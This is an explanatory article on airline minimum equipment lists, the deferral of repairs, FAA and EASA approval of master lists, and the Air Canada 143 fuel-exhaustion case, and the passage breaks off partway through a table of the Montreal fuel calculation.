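# Minimum equipment lists and deferred defects in airline dispatch, and their use as a model for exceptions to AI safeguards

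## What a minimum equipment list is and why aviation has one

A minimum equipment list (MEL) is an airline's regulator-approved list of equipment that may be out of order while an aircraft keeps flying. Each entry gives the conditions for flying without the item and, nearly always, a deadline for repairing it. When a fault turns up between flights, the pilots and mechanics look up the item. If it is listed and they can meet the conditions, the aircraft may leave with the fault unrepaired. This authorised delay in repair is called a deferral. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the lists and oversees their use.

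Airlines need a minimum equipment list because the ordinary rule is strict. Under US law, an aircraft is airworthy only if it conforms to its type certificate and is in a condition for safe operation. The type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design, including the installed equipment, so an aircraft with a dead instrument no longer conforms. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a guidance circular for airlines and other large operators, states that flying with an inoperative item breaks the law unless that item is on the operator's approved list. "Inoperative" also covers equipment that still runs but does not consistently stay within its approved limits.

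This default requires more working equipment than any single flight needs to be safe, because a type certificate has to cover every kind of flight the design may make. For example, the FAA says that a flight that will not encounter ice does not need working airframe de-icing equipment, and that an aircraft that will not fly at night does not need a working landing light.

Designers build redundancy into many of an airliner's functions, so that a single failure does not disable them. The FAA's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991) gave the US system much of its present legal form. In it, the agency reasoned from experience that an aircraft does not always need every installed component, since the remaining equipment can provide an acceptable level of safety. A flight with a broken item must still meet that standard.

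Limiting how an aircraft is flown can sometimes compensate for failed equipment when there is no spare unit. *Minimum Equipment Lists* (Hessburg, 2000), a trade-magazine column, describes a pressurised aeroplane whose pressurisation has failed. It can fly safely if it stays at or below 10,000 feet, where people can breathe the outside air, or if everyone aboard has supplemental oxygen. Flight limits cannot compensate for the loss of some other equipment. The FAA gives the example of oil pressure and temperature gauges, which must work on every flight unless the crew has another approved means of monitoring the engine.

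The other reason for the lists is that delays cost money. Hessburg cites FAA data for 1994 showing that delays cost airlines $2.5 billion and passengers $7.0 billion a year, with an average delay of about 14 minutes. These figures cover delays in general, and he does not separate out those caused by broken equipment, so they show the financial pressure on airlines better than they show how much the lists save.

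The strict rule may also work against safety. In 1985 the FAA, answering a request from the manufacturer Beech Aircraft, ruled that everything installed in an aircraft had to function as designed unless an approved list provided otherwise. Small commercial operators of single-engine aircraft could not have a list at that time. If they bought an optional instrument, they had to keep it working or stay on the ground, which gave them a reason not to buy it. The FAA concluded that some of them must have put off buying equipment that would have made their flights safer or more efficient, though this was a supposition and the agency gave no count of such operators.

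### The master list and the operator's list

Two documents are called minimum equipment lists. The first, the master minimum equipment list (MMEL, or master list), covers one aircraft type. The manufacturer proposes it, usually during certification, and a board of FAA specialists develops the approved version. According to *Minimum Equipment Lists (MEL) Part 2* (Hessburg, 2001), an item qualifies only if, with that item inoperative, flight would remain acceptably safe even after the next critical component failed.

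An airline dispatches aircraft under its own minimum equipment list, which it writes from the master list. It chooses the items for which it wants relief and adds the procedures that its crews and mechanics will follow, so two airlines flying the same aircraft type can have different lists. The airline then submits its list to its principal inspector, the FAA official assigned to approve and oversee its programme.

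An operator's list may be stricter than the master list but never looser. The FAA applies this rule to each part of an entry: the number of units that must work, the repair category that sets the deadline, the conditions (called provisos) and the procedures. An operator's list must also be at least as strict as the federal regulations, the limitations in the aircraft's flight manual, and any airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory FAA order for a particular aircraft type or piece of equipment.

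The operator's list must also be more exact. Master lists cover many kinds of operator, so some entries are deliberately general. The entry for distance measuring equipment, which shows the aircraft's distance from a ground station, may read only "As required by 14 CFR" (the federal aviation regulations). The FAA forbids airlines to copy that phrase. An acceptable version allows the unit to be inoperative as long as the flight stays below flight level 240, roughly 24,000 feet. A pilot at the gate can check that limit against the flight plan instead of having to search the regulations.

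### Equipment that is not on the list

Any item that is related to airworthiness and is not on the approved list must work. The list therefore doesn't have to say that an airliner needs its wings, rudder, engines and landing gear. The FAA applies the same rule to an item that the master list would allow to be inoperative but that the airline has left off its own list. If an airline installs new equipment across part of a fleet, it may keep flying under its existing list, but it may not defer repairs to the new equipment until the FAA has approved a revision to the list.

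An unforeseen fault therefore keeps the aircraft on the ground. The crew cannot make an exception at the gate, even for good reasons. Anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it in advance, to people who are not trying to meet a departure time.

Some equipment may never go on the list. The FAA set out the exclusions for airlines in the 1991 rule:

- items that the type's airworthiness requirements call for and that are essential for safe operation under all operating conditions;
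- items that an airworthiness directive requires to be operable, unless the directive itself provides otherwise;
- items that the operating rules require for the specific operation.

Because the first exclusion joins its two criteria with "and," an item that certification requires can still go on the list, provided an aircraft is safe without it in some conditions. If the FAA had barred everything that certification requires, operators could defer very little.

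Industry opposed the second exclusion. The Aerospace Industries Association, a manufacturers' group, argued that an airworthiness directive describes one way of correcting a defect, often a permanent hardware change chosen for cost and speed of installation, and that an airline could often reach the same level of safety for a short time by other means. In response, the FAA dropped a flat ban from its proposal and allowed a directive to permit deferral, but the directive takes precedence over the list where the two conflict.

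### What approval does in law

In US law, an approved list counts as an approved change to the type design, not just a promise by the regulator to overlook a fault. An aircraft flying with a listed item broken therefore still conforms to an approved design and is fully airworthy, provided every condition is met. The AviationPros column *MEL magic* says more lightly that "magic makes it airworthy!" when a technically unairworthy aircraft has an approved list.

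The FAA's proposal for airlines called the minimum equipment list a "change", and manufacturers objected to the word because a change to a type design can require a new round of certification. The Aerospace Industries Association warned that recertifying for each entry would be prohibitively expensive and improve nothing, and it suggested "deviation" instead. The FAA kept "change" but added "without requiring recertification", reasoning that the aircraft still meets the safety requirements for certification while it is temporarily short of some equipment. Conner Air Lines, a carrier, worried that the FAA could now rewrite an airline's list at will by amending the airline's operations specifications, the document that sets out what the airline may do. The FAA replied that the list is approved separately and that such an amendment would not alter it.

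The conditions are part of what the regulator approved, so an operator that ignores one no longer has an approved design. The FAA therefore considers an aircraft unairworthy unless it complies with all the applicable criteria. Suppose an airline defers the repair of a landing light on the condition that the aircraft flies only by day. If the aircraft takes off after dark, its legal position is the same as if no list existed. A list also cannot excuse anyone from the operating rules.

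Hessburg points out that a mechanic who releases an aircraft with a properly deferred item commits no violation, because the minimum equipment list is part of the airline's approved manual. The pilot in command can still refuse the deferral and demand a repair before departure, since the list sets only the minimum that must work.

### Other ways to fly with something missing or broken

Three neighbouring arrangements look similar in practice and rest on different approvals.

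The configuration deviation list covers parts missing from the outside of the aircraft. It grew out of what the industry called a "missing parts list", a record of nonstructural external parts found missing after a flight. The manufacturer may draw one up during certification but is not required to. Engineers in the FAA's certification service approve it, while the inspectors who oversee the airline approve the minimum equipment list. A missing external part can affect how the aircraft flies, so an entry may carry a fuel or performance penalty that the airline must include in its planning for each flight.

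Programmes for nonessential equipment and furnishings cover items that have no effect on safe flight under any operating conditions, such as cosmetic trim strips. They began with passenger convenience items in the cabin, galleys and lavatories, and the FAA later extended them to nonessential items anywhere on the aircraft. The airline evaluates these items itself, using a process the FAA has approved. The questions the FAA suggests include whether the item could cause fire or smoke, upset a required system, or add to the crew's workload at a critical time. The airline cannot defer an item this way if nobody can identify or isolate the cause of the fault.

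The FAA does not let an airline treat a component of a listed system as a furnishing to avoid the conditions on that system. The programme also excludes dirt, worn paint and infestations of rodents or insects. A note in the standard wording expressly excludes the ashtrays on the outside of lavatory doors.

A special flight permit, or ferry permit, is a one-off permission for a particular aircraft to fly, typically to a place where it can be repaired. Under the 1991 rule, an airline may use one even if the inoperative equipment is barred from the minimum equipment list because every flight needs it or because the operating rules require it.

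### How the system developed

The FAA dates the concept to 1953 for airlines, and that year's rules partly support the date. The Federal Register (1953), the US government's official journal, published new rules requiring scheduled interstate airlines to have certain instruments and equipment working before take-off, with an exception for "continuance of flight with equipment inoperative". Each airline's manual had to include procedures for dispatching or continuing a flight if a required item failed en route. This wording suggests that the exception was meant for an aeroplane already partway through its journey, which is narrower than modern practice.

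Lists for each model followed in the mid-1950s, according to Hessburg. At first, individual inspectors of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, mainly decided what the lists contained, judging each item on their own knowledge of the aeroplane. Some allowed only the simplest equipment to be inoperative and others were far more liberal, so airlines flying the same model ended up with different lists. Operators complained of favouritism when they found that a competitor had a looser list. By the mid-1960s, on Hessburg's account, the FAA had taken central control and was publishing a master list for each large type. The rule that an airline's list may never be looser than the master list addresses the old complaint, because it limits how lenient an inspector can be.

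The mid-1960s date is less certain than the others. The FAA's 1991 rule dates several steps in the history but not this one. In *Aircraft Minimum Equipment List*, Obadimu, Karanikas and Kourousi date the list's introduction to the late 1960s and describe dispatch before then as a matter of negotiation between operators and regulators. The concept must be older, given the 1953 rules, but their account may fairly describe the change from local bargaining to a standard document.

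The FAA later extended the concept to smaller commercial operators such as air taxis, covering their multi-engine aircraft in 1978 and their single-engine aircraft in 1991. The 1991 rule also aligned the requirements for different classes of operator. An earlier inspection study had found considerable misunderstanding of the concept, and some airlines had written procedures that conflicted with the operating regulations.

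Private flying has separate rules. According to the FAA's *Minimum Equipment Requirements for General Aviation Operations Under FAR Part 91* (1991), operators of aircraft without a master list once had to repair every discrepancy before flying, even an inessential one. An amendment of December 1988 relaxed this requirement. A private operator may now use the master list as its own minimum equipment list, together with a letter of authorisation and a document setting out its procedures. The FAA treats the package as a supplemental type certificate, the form of approval it uses for major modifications. Owners of small aircraft without turbine engines can fly with some broken equipment without any list. Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the broken item must not be part of the basic equipment required to certify the aircraft for daytime visual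 flight, or anything that the aircraft's equipment list or the rules require for that flight. The owner must also remove or deactivate the item and label it.

The international standard is Annex 6 to the convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the part on general aviation aeroplanes, which requires a list approved by the country where the aircraft is registered and "based on the relevant master minimum equipment list". The FAA maintains that its letters to private operators meet this requirement, but it concedes that some foreign authorities may not accept them. This is presumably because an operator who flies on the master list itself has not written its own list.

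## How equipment gets onto the master list

A manufacturer must justify separately each item it proposes for the master list. An airline that wants to add an item later must make the same kind of case. The FAA may reject an item solely because the supporting information is inadequate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), for example, publishes a model entry under which an airliner may depart with the cockpit door lock out of order, even though the lock keeps intruders away from the pilots. EASA writes these models so that manufacturers of different aircraft ask for similar concessions, and a manufacturer can cite one to support its own entry.

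### What a proposal must justify

The FAA's 2023 circular lists 16 points that a proposal should cover. The agency wrote them for equipment installed after certification, but it tells airlines to have the same information ready when they request any other addition to the master list. Some points are clerical, such as the item's title and a description of the system. Most of the others concern what would happen on a flight without the item.

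The proposal must describe the effect of dispatching the aircraft with the item inoperative. If the cockpit door lock doesn't work, for example, the pilots can't use it to control who enters. The proposal must also explain what will do the item's job instead, which the FAA calls the transfer of function. Sometimes a spare unit takes over, or another instrument shows the same information. For the door lock, EASA suggests crew procedures for controlling access, which may use other locking features already on the aircraft.

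Procedures like these add to the pilots' workload, so the FAA also wants to know by how much and what would reduce the risk. EASA lets applicants study this in a simulator or on a test flight.

The applicant must identify the certification requirements and operating rules that call for the item. It must also report any conflict with an airworthiness directive or with the limitations and procedures in the flight manual.

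Two further points are whether an emergency procedure depends on the item and how its absence would affect the aircraft's capability in an emergency. EASA uses radios as an example. On some aircraft, a pilot who loses all normal electrical power turns on an emergency switch, and afterwards only the number one radio works. That radio must therefore work at departure, although the number two radio may be inoperative. Other aircraft automatically connect whatever electrical supply is left, so either radio could still have power. On those aircraft, EASA sees no reason why the inoperative radio must be number two.

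The proposal must also set out the procedures that would make the flight acceptable. A maintenance procedure, marked (M), is work that must be done on the aircraft before it flies with the item inoperative, such as disconnecting a faulty unit. An operations procedure, marked (O), changes how the crew plan or conduct the flight. At this stage EASA normally asks only for each procedure's purpose, but it can require the details if the justification depends on them.

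### The next critical failure

The FAA's list also includes the "next most critical failure". To find it, analysts assume the item is already broken when the aircraft leaves, then look for the further failure that would do the most harm. EASA applies the same test to take-off, continued flight and landing.

This guards against the easy mistake of deferring a repair just because another unit does the same job. An aircraft with two such units may fly perfectly well on one, but it takes off without a backup, so a failure of the remaining unit matters much more than it would with both working. The case for deferral must rest on what would happen after that second failure, or on evidence that it is sufficiently unlikely.

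EASA adds a separate test for equipment that protects against outside events, such as fire or ice. A broken fire extinguisher has no effect on a normal flight and may not matter even if another component fails, but it matters if there is a fire. *Development of the Minimum Equipment List* (Obadimu, Karanikas and Kourousis, 2020) describes how this works for the lavatory extinguisher on the Bombardier CL600, a business jet. If the extinguisher is inoperative, the crew must keep the lavatory door locked and put a "do not enter" notice on it, so that passengers can't start a fire inside.

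For the cockpit door, the obvious outside event is an attempt to force a way in. A door that stays shut can also be dangerous, for example if both pilots become incapacitated and another crew member has to get in. Some doors also have a function that responds to a sudden loss of cabin pressure and depends on the locking system. EASA requires the replacement procedures to account for this function on aircraft that have it.

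Hidden failures make the remaining failures harder to count. Suppose an aircraft with one item broken is two further failures away from catastrophe. If one of those could already have happened unnoticed, the aircraft may be only one failure away. EASA therefore wants a check before each flight to rule out the hidden failure, where practicable. If a check is not practicable, the applicant should report the combination of failures and review it with the agency. This analysis covers only failures that someone has thought of.

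### Who reviews the proposal

In the United States, the Flight Operations Evaluation Board turns the manufacturer's proposal into a master list. As the FAA described it in 2023, the board consists of technical specialists, engineering representatives and inspectors from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Division. Three other FAA divisions must then agree: those for air transportation, aircraft maintenance, and general and commercial aviation. The manager of the Aircraft Evaluation Division gives final approval.

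The board also handles revisions. An airline can petition for a new item through the local FAA office that oversees it or go directly to the Aircraft Evaluation Division.

Because a revision takes time, the FAA has quicker routes for some equipment. A "global change" is a concession that airlines may adopt before the FAA revises each master list, and it usually applies to many aircraft types. The agency can use one when a new regulation or technology puts unfamiliar equipment on many aircraft. For a modification to a particular type, the Aircraft Evaluation Division can issue an approval letter that sets the conditions for flying with the new equipment inoperative. The FAA advises companies to request the letter while it is still certifying the modification, because a later request can delay the concession.

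If nobody made that request, the airline's local FAA office can sometimes evaluate the equipment instead. The master list must already mention that kind of equipment in general terms, for example as "autopilot". The airline, using its safety management system, and the principal inspector must both find no hazard in the proposal. The local office cannot consider an item if the Aircraft Evaluation Division has already evaluated it and refused relief. Without this rule, an airline could take a rejected request to a more sympathetic inspector, and lists could become uneven again, as they were in the 1950s.

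### The European safety assessment

In Europe, a company applying for a type certificate must include a master list in its application to EASA. The list must maintain an acceptable level of safety "as intended by the applicable requirements". EASA explains that the aircraft need not strictly comply with a requirement if other measures preserve the requirement's overall intent. Those measures can be tighter operating limits, a transfer of the function to another system, or new procedures for the crew or mechanics.

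Every item needs at least a qualitative assessment, in which the applicant reasons through the consequences without calculating probabilities. The applicant first considers the flight as planned, with the item broken and the proposed conditions in force. EASA accepts the operational consequences if they are rated "minor" or have no safety effect.

The applicant cannot simply copy the severity ratings from certification. A failure that surprises the pilots in flight may be less serious if they know about it before departure and prepare for it. But a fault that adds a little work during one flight may tire a crew that has to cope with it on several, so EASA may want a limit on the kind of flying allowed.

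The assessment then adds the worst next failure and, separately, any outside event the item protects against. Neither combination is allowed to produce a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. In certification, a catastrophic condition would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those aboard. A hazardous condition involves a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people.

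EASA may allow exceptions if the applicant supports them with numbers. It requires a numerical assessment when both of the following are true:

- The item plays a part in a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, and no operating limit or procedure reduces the severity.
- With the item inoperative, the aircraft is one failure away from a hazardous condition, or one or two failures away from a catastrophic one.

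A manufacturer can therefore avoid the calculation by accepting a restriction that removes the danger. When it does need the calculation, it uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The results have to meet these thresholds, which give the probability of the failure condition per flight hour while the item is inoperative:

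| Severity of the failure condition | Objective | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Hazardous | 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |

An item that meets the objective needs no special calculation of how long it may stay broken. EASA will consider only a limited number of items that fall between the objective and the upper limit. It reviews each one with the applicant and caps how long an aircraft may fly with the item broken. If an item contributes to several catastrophic or hazardous conditions, each condition has to meet its own threshold.

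The amendments in EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List* (2025) did not change these thresholds. When EASA first adopted its specifications, it described the target level of safety as consistent with the recommendation of a US advisory group, the Airplane-level Safety Analysis Working Group. The 16 points in the FAA's circular do not include a probability calculation, although the FAA can ask for further information.

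The precision of these figures can mislead, because a calculated probability is only as good as the failure rates and combinations of failures in the fault tree. EASA seems to recognise this, since it uses the numbers only to supplement the qualitative assessment. It also warns applicants against relying on precedent. Approval of the same item on another aircraft type does not in itself show an acceptable level of safety, because the systems and the type of flying may differ.

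For aircraft certified under older or different rules, EASA accepts engineering judgement and service history instead of a detailed calculation, provided the system is simple and conventional. Even then, no single failure may lead to catastrophe while the item is inoperative.

Computerised engine controls need a separate approval. The engine manufacturer must show that engines will not lose thrust control too often if airlines leave certain faults unrepaired for a set time, and the aircraft manufacturer must keep the master list consistent with that result. An aircraft should not depart if a critical function of its engine control has failed completely.

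### Reading an entry

The usual format for a master list has five columns. This is how EASA's model entry for the cockpit door lock fills them:

| Column | Entry for the door lock |
|---|---|
| Item | 52-51-1-1A, flight crew compartment door, locking system |
| Repair interval | B |
| Number installed | – |
| Number required for dispatch | 0 |
| Remarks or exceptions | (M) (O) May be inoperative if the lock is deactivated, the door is in a safe position for take-off and landing, and the crew use other procedures to control access |

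The number 52 is the industry's standard code for doors. Under the FAA's scheme, interval B gives the airline three calendar days to make the repair, not counting the day the fault was recorded. EASA uses a dash where the number of units varies or does not apply, and an airline should replace the dash with the actual number where possible. The zero means the aircraft may leave with no working lock.

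The remarks column summarises the safety case. Mechanics must deactivate the lock under the (M) procedure so that the crew do not have to deal with an intermittent lock. The same procedure covers any means needed to hold the door safely during take-off and landing. The (O) procedure must set out how the crew control access in line with the national aviation security programme. EASA adds that a manufacturer may need to shorten the three days after considering the effect on safety and security.

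A neighbouring entry allows the functions that control entry to the cockpit to be inoperative too, but only if an emergency means of entry still works in case the pilots are incapacitated. This condition comes from analysing what could happen next, and the airline can check it before departure.

The master list for the Bell 412 helicopter has a simpler entry for its air data units. According to Obadimu and colleagues, two units are installed and one is required, with the remark that the second unit must be fully operative. Once one unit is broken, the other is the obvious candidate for the next critical failure.

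A manufacturer can sometimes offer airlines a choice of conditions for the same equipment. The 2025 edition of EASA's specifications added a model for tyre pressure monitors with two versions, both of which allow dispatch with no monitors working. An airline that sets up another way of monitoring the pressure gets repair interval C, which is ten days in the FAA's scheme. An airline whose maintenance programme already includes a periodic pressure check gets interval D, which is 120 days, and needs no additional procedure.

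### What happens when airlines write their own lists

All of this analysis goes into the master list, which the airline then has to turn into a list for its own fleet and routes. Obadimu and colleagues' main finding was that the guidance for this second step is weaker. They reviewed the published research, the regulators' standards, and reports of accidents and incidents connected with these lists. They did not survey manufacturers or airlines, so their evidence is better on what the guidance contains than on how often airlines apply it badly.

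The review found no approved standard method for developing an operator's list. Regulators described what the list had to achieve but gave little help with how to produce it. The review also found ambiguous rules and very little research on the subject, and concluded that poor training and inexperience could lead airlines to misapply their lists.

Some of its evidence is old. In the late 1980s, for example, the FAA sent 15 teams to inspect 35 commuter airlines and recorded 87 findings about minimum equipment lists. That is a high number for 35 airlines, but the inspections took place before the 1991 rule and are not evidence of how well airlines manage their lists today.

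The review's technical argument is less dated. Manufacturers analyse components and systems under assumed conditions, but an airline may operate in different ones, and broken items may interact with each other and with the way its crews work. The review compares a British airline, whose aircraft spend long periods in the cold, with a Chinese airline, whose aircraft are exposed to dust and sand. Both could start from the same master list. The review recommends that airlines analyse the whole system, including the people who work in it, instead of relying on the manufacturer's analysis of its parts.

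An operator's list only has to be no looser than the master list, so the rule itself does not force an airline to do the extra analysis that the review favors. The review overstates the requirement when it says the operator's list must be more restrictive because the master list is generic.

Regulators have since filled in some of the gaps. The FAA's 2023 circular describes the sections that an operator's list must contain and the vague wording that inspectors may not approve. The circular is guidance, and the FAA calls it an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. In Europe, EASA's *CS-MMEL Issue 4* brought the repair interval for collision-avoidance equipment and the relief on long-range communications into line with the FAA's. These changes make master lists more alike, but they are less help to an airline engineer who has to decide whether a standard condition is strict enough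 for a particular route.

### Manufacturers take over the evaluation board

The FAA has also changed how it produces master lists. Under a newer process, the manufacturer manages the Flight Operations Evaluation Board for its own aircraft. The agency set out a new publication process in an internal notice, N 8900.707, and followed it in May 2026 with the FAA's *Supplement to N 8900.707, New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2026). The supplement revises the wording of the approval page for manufacturers that use the new process. Aviation Week's *FAA Lauds New, OEM-Centric MMEL Process* reports that the process is "in full swing" and that the FAA plans to streamline it further. ("OEM" stands for original equipment manufacturer.)

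The FAA restricts the full text of the supplement to its own network. The public summary refers to an FAA approval page, which suggests that the agency still has to approve the list. The summary does not specify who signs the list, how the manufacturer and the agency now divide the work of drafting and reviewing it, or whether the three FAA divisions must still concur. It is also unclear whether FAA specialists still work through each item or mainly check what the manufacturer has prepared.

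The case for giving manufacturers this role is reasonable. A slow revision can keep aircraft on the ground for faults that everyone involved considers harmless. The FAA had already created global changes and approval letters to shorten the wait. The manufacturer also has the design data and knows how the systems interact, so it can probably prepare a revision faster than a board that has to request that information.

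A manufacturer has a commercial interest in a generous list, because airlines prefer aircraft that leave on time, and allowing more equipment to be broken makes delays less likely. Much of the assessment also depends on judgement about which failure is the worst, how much extra work a crew can manage, and whether a procedure can replace a piece of equipment. A company that makes these judgements about its own design may overlook the same problem in both the design and the list.

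Manufacturers already had a large part in the work before this change, because the FAA's board always started from their proposals. In Europe, the manufacturer also drafts the list, and EASA approves it. But EASA specifies when the manufacturer must bring a problem to the agency, such as when a probability misses the objective or when nobody can check for a hidden failure. The independence of the American process depends on whether FAA specialists have similar points at which to intervene, and whether they have the time and information to dispute the manufacturer's answers.

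## What must be done before an aircraft leaves with a defect

An approved entry sets the terms for flying with something broken, but mechanics, a dispatcher and the pilots have to meet those terms before the aircraft leaves. Suppose an airliner in the United States lands with its distance measuring equipment out of order. The airline's list allows the aircraft to fly without it only below flight level 240.

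### From the log entry to the captain's acceptance

The pilots write the fault in the aircraft's log. Before the next take-off, the airline must repair the equipment or defer the repair. The date of the entry determines when the repair is due.

A mechanic then finds out what has failed. Only qualified maintenance staff may do the troubleshooting that decides which entry applies, unless the FAA has approved another arrangement. The FAA's *Operator Use of Engineering Change Authorizations (EA), Engineering Change Orders (EO)* (2021), a one-year notice to inspectors, lets an airline defer a chafed wire or broken switch together with the listed item, but not a part that also serves something else, such as a leaking duct that carries hot air from an engine. Any warning system connected with the broken item must still work unless the master list specifically allows otherwise. A mechanic who finds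 damage beyond what the entry covers must refuse the deferral.

The airline must then match the fault to an entry in the minimum equipment list. If no entry fits, nobody at the airline has the authority to release the aircraft for a normal flight. An airline may have a maintenance control office that confirms the aircraft is airworthy and passes the details to the people running the flight, and anyone in this chain can stop the aircraft.

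If the entry is marked (M), someone must complete the maintenance procedure before departure. For a navigation unit, this might mean pulling its circuit breaker and fitting a collar so that nobody pushes it back in by accident. Other methods in the FAA notice include disconnecting and securing an electrical plug, capping loose wires, and draining or capping a pipe. An airline can authorise other qualified people to do simple procedures, but maintenance staff should do anything that needs special skill, tools or test equipment. Maintenance staff may keep investigating the fault during the deferral, under detailed instructions at least as strict as the list, but this does not extend the repair deadline.

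The mechanic also labels the broken item with a placard so the crew know not to rely on it. Some entries require the crew to treat a second item as inoperative even though it still works. The airline must placard that item too, and the crew must not use it until mechanics have repaired the original fault.

The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, adds the deferral to the dispatch release, the document that sets the conditions on which the flight may begin or continue. An airliner held below flight level 240 normally burns more fuel than at its usual cruising height, so the dispatcher must calculate a new flight plan. The aircraft may need more fuel, a lighter load or a different route around bad weather. The FAA lists 19 kinds of limitation that a deferral can impose on a flight, including restrictions on icing, braking and cargo heating. In scheduled airline operations, the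 dispatcher shares responsibility for the aircraft's airworthiness with the captain and the airline, and must refuse to release a flight that cannot meet the conditions.

The captain makes the final decision and can still refuse the aircraft, so the crew must have direct access to the list at all times before take-off. Having someone read it to them over the telephone or radio is not enough.

Operations procedures, marked (O), can apply during the flight, so some of the work remains after departure. Flight crews normally carry them out, but other staff may take part, such as those who calculate how to load the aircraft. The airline remains responsible for the result, whoever does the work.

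### Why the wording has to be specific

The ban on copying "As required by 14 CFR" from the master list is one of several limits on vague wording. The FAA also will not approve an entry that allows an item to be inoperative "provided procedures do not require its use" or "if alternate procedures are established and used". These phrases leave each reader to work out the condition, so a dispatcher and a captain could reach different answers about the same flight.

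The agency's formatting advice has the same purpose. Airlines should letter each proviso and join them with "and". If there are two acceptable sets of conditions, the airline should write out both in full instead of linking them with "or", presumably so that nobody meets half of one set and half of the other. An entry may also contain notes, which offer help but are not part of the provisos. Following a note does not excuse the airline from any condition.

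The list can refer to another manual for the full procedure. If the FAA has approved or accepted that manual, the airline may change the procedure there without having the list approved again. This saves a good deal of paperwork, but the person at the aircraft has to know that they need to consult the second manual as well.

### When something fails after the aircraft leaves the gate

The list applies until the pilot begins to apply power for take-off. If the distance measuring equipment fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the crew cannot simply carry on under the original release. The captain has to contact the dispatcher and the maintenance organisation, and together they choose one of three courses:

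- The aircraft goes back for repair. It must do so if the item is not on the list, or if the weather, aircraft performance, loading or fuel could make the failure unsafe on this flight.
- The aircraft goes back so that staff can complete the maintenance or operations procedure.
- The crew complete the deferral where they are, using a procedure that the FAA has approved for this purpose. Maintenance staff can coordinate with them, but cannot direct them through any fault-finding that the procedure does not cover.

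The dispatcher would also have to recalculate the flight plan for the new altitude limit and amend the release before take-off. If the entry calls for a mechanic's inspection, the aircraft has to wait for the mechanic.

Once the pilot has applied take-off power, the crew handle any new failure by following the flight manual and the airline's emergency and operating checklists. If the equipment fails in the cruise, the altitude limit in the minimum equipment list does not apply to the rest of that flight. The airline must repair or defer the fault before the aircraft takes off again.

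This is a sensible cut-off, because until then the crew can stay on the ground at little risk. But it gives crews an incentive to report faults late, because a fault noticed just before take-off can cause a long delay, while the same fault noticed just afterwards causes none until the aircraft lands. The rule therefore depends on crews reporting faults as soon as they notice them.

### Air Canada 143: how a grounded aircraft came to leave

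On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel while flying from Ottawa to Edmonton. Captain Pearson, who was also a glider pilot, landed it without engine power at a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. In the *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, Judge Lockwood (1985) traced the accident to a deferral that a mechanic in Edmonton had handled properly.

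The aircraft had three fuel gauges, all driven by one processor with two channels, either of which was normally enough. During a routine check in Edmonton, a technician, Yaremko, found all three gauges blank. He pulled the circuit breaker for channel 2, and the gauges came back. He taped and marked the breaker, put a "see log book" label above the gauges, and deferred the fault under an entry that allowed one channel to be inoperative. The main condition was that someone confirm the fuel load independently after each refuelling. Yaremko did this with measuring sticks under the wings, and the captain accepted the aircraft. The gauges worked all the way to Montreal.

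In Montreal another technician, Ouellet, came aboard to take the next set of stick readings. He could not understand why the breaker was out, because he had been taught that one channel would take over automatically if the other failed. While waiting for the fuel truck, he pushed the breaker in to run a self-test on the processor, and the gauges went blank. The fueller then arrived and distracted him, and he left the breaker in. Expert evidence suggested that pulling it again might not have restored the gauges.

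Ouellet had turned a deferrable fault into one that the airline could not defer, because a separate entry required at least two of the three gauges to work. The aircraft should have stayed on the ground until it had a new processor. Montreal had none in stock, although one was available in Edmonton.

Pearson had met the incoming captain near the airport parking lot, and came away from a brief talk about the fuel system mistakenly thinking that the aircraft had been flying with blank gauges for at least a day and a half. What he saw in the cockpit, the log entry and the flight plan were all compatible with this mistake. The gauges were blank, as he expected, and he assumed that a taped breaker was out. Yaremko had written in the log that he found the gauges blank, but not that he had got them working again. The flight plan listed the faulty channel and the need for a stick check.

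Pearson read both entries in the list. He testified that he understood the aircraft could not legally fly under the list on board. But he believed that Maintenance Central, the airline's maintenance control office, had a fuller master list and could override the one in the cockpit. He said he raised the problem with a technician, who told him that Maintenance Central had cleared the aircraft. Both technicians denied this, and nobody else in the cockpit heard it. Lockwood did not decide whose version was right, but he established that Maintenance Central had not cleared the aircraft. He accepted that Pearson's belief was honest but held that it could not justify the departure.

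Pearson had some reason to think exceptions were possible. An Air Canada director responsible for operations engineering estimated that crews had asked for and received illegal relief from the list about twice a month. Two months after Gimli, Maintenance Central offered another 767 captain relief under an item in the master list that was not in Air Canada's own. He refused and said he would use only the list on the aircraft. Maintenance Central had obtained its copy of the master list from a Boeing representative, against company policy. Managers told the inquiry that the airline's list was absolute, but their staff had been allowing exceptions to it.

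The technicians also had the authority to ground the aircraft. Ouellet did not read the list, and his colleague Bourbeau read only the entry that the log mentioned. Bourbeau thought Maintenance Central already knew about the blank gauges, because a number in the log showed that the fault had been entered in its computer. The computer did list the fault, but as a faulty channel rather than as blank gauges. Three people could have refused the aircraft, and each relied partly on a decision he thought someone else had made.

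### A fuel check that gave the wrong answer

The crew and technicians carried out the stick check but got the calculation wrong. The sticks measured the depth of fuel in centimetres. Tables on board converted this to litres, and someone then had to convert litres to kilograms, the unit the 767 used. Most of Air Canada's aircraft used pounds, and the fueller supplied the usual conversion factor, 1.77, which converts litres to pounds. The factor for kilograms is about 0.8.

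Lockwood reconstructed the Montreal calculation from the stick readings and a technician's notes:

| | As probably calculated | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board (7,682 litres) | 13,597, taken to be kilograms | 6,180 kg |
| Minimum required for the flight | 22,300 kg | 22,300 kg |
| Fuel to add | 8,703, taken to be kilograms | 16,120 kg |
| Litres to load | 4,916, rounded to 5,000 | 20,036 |

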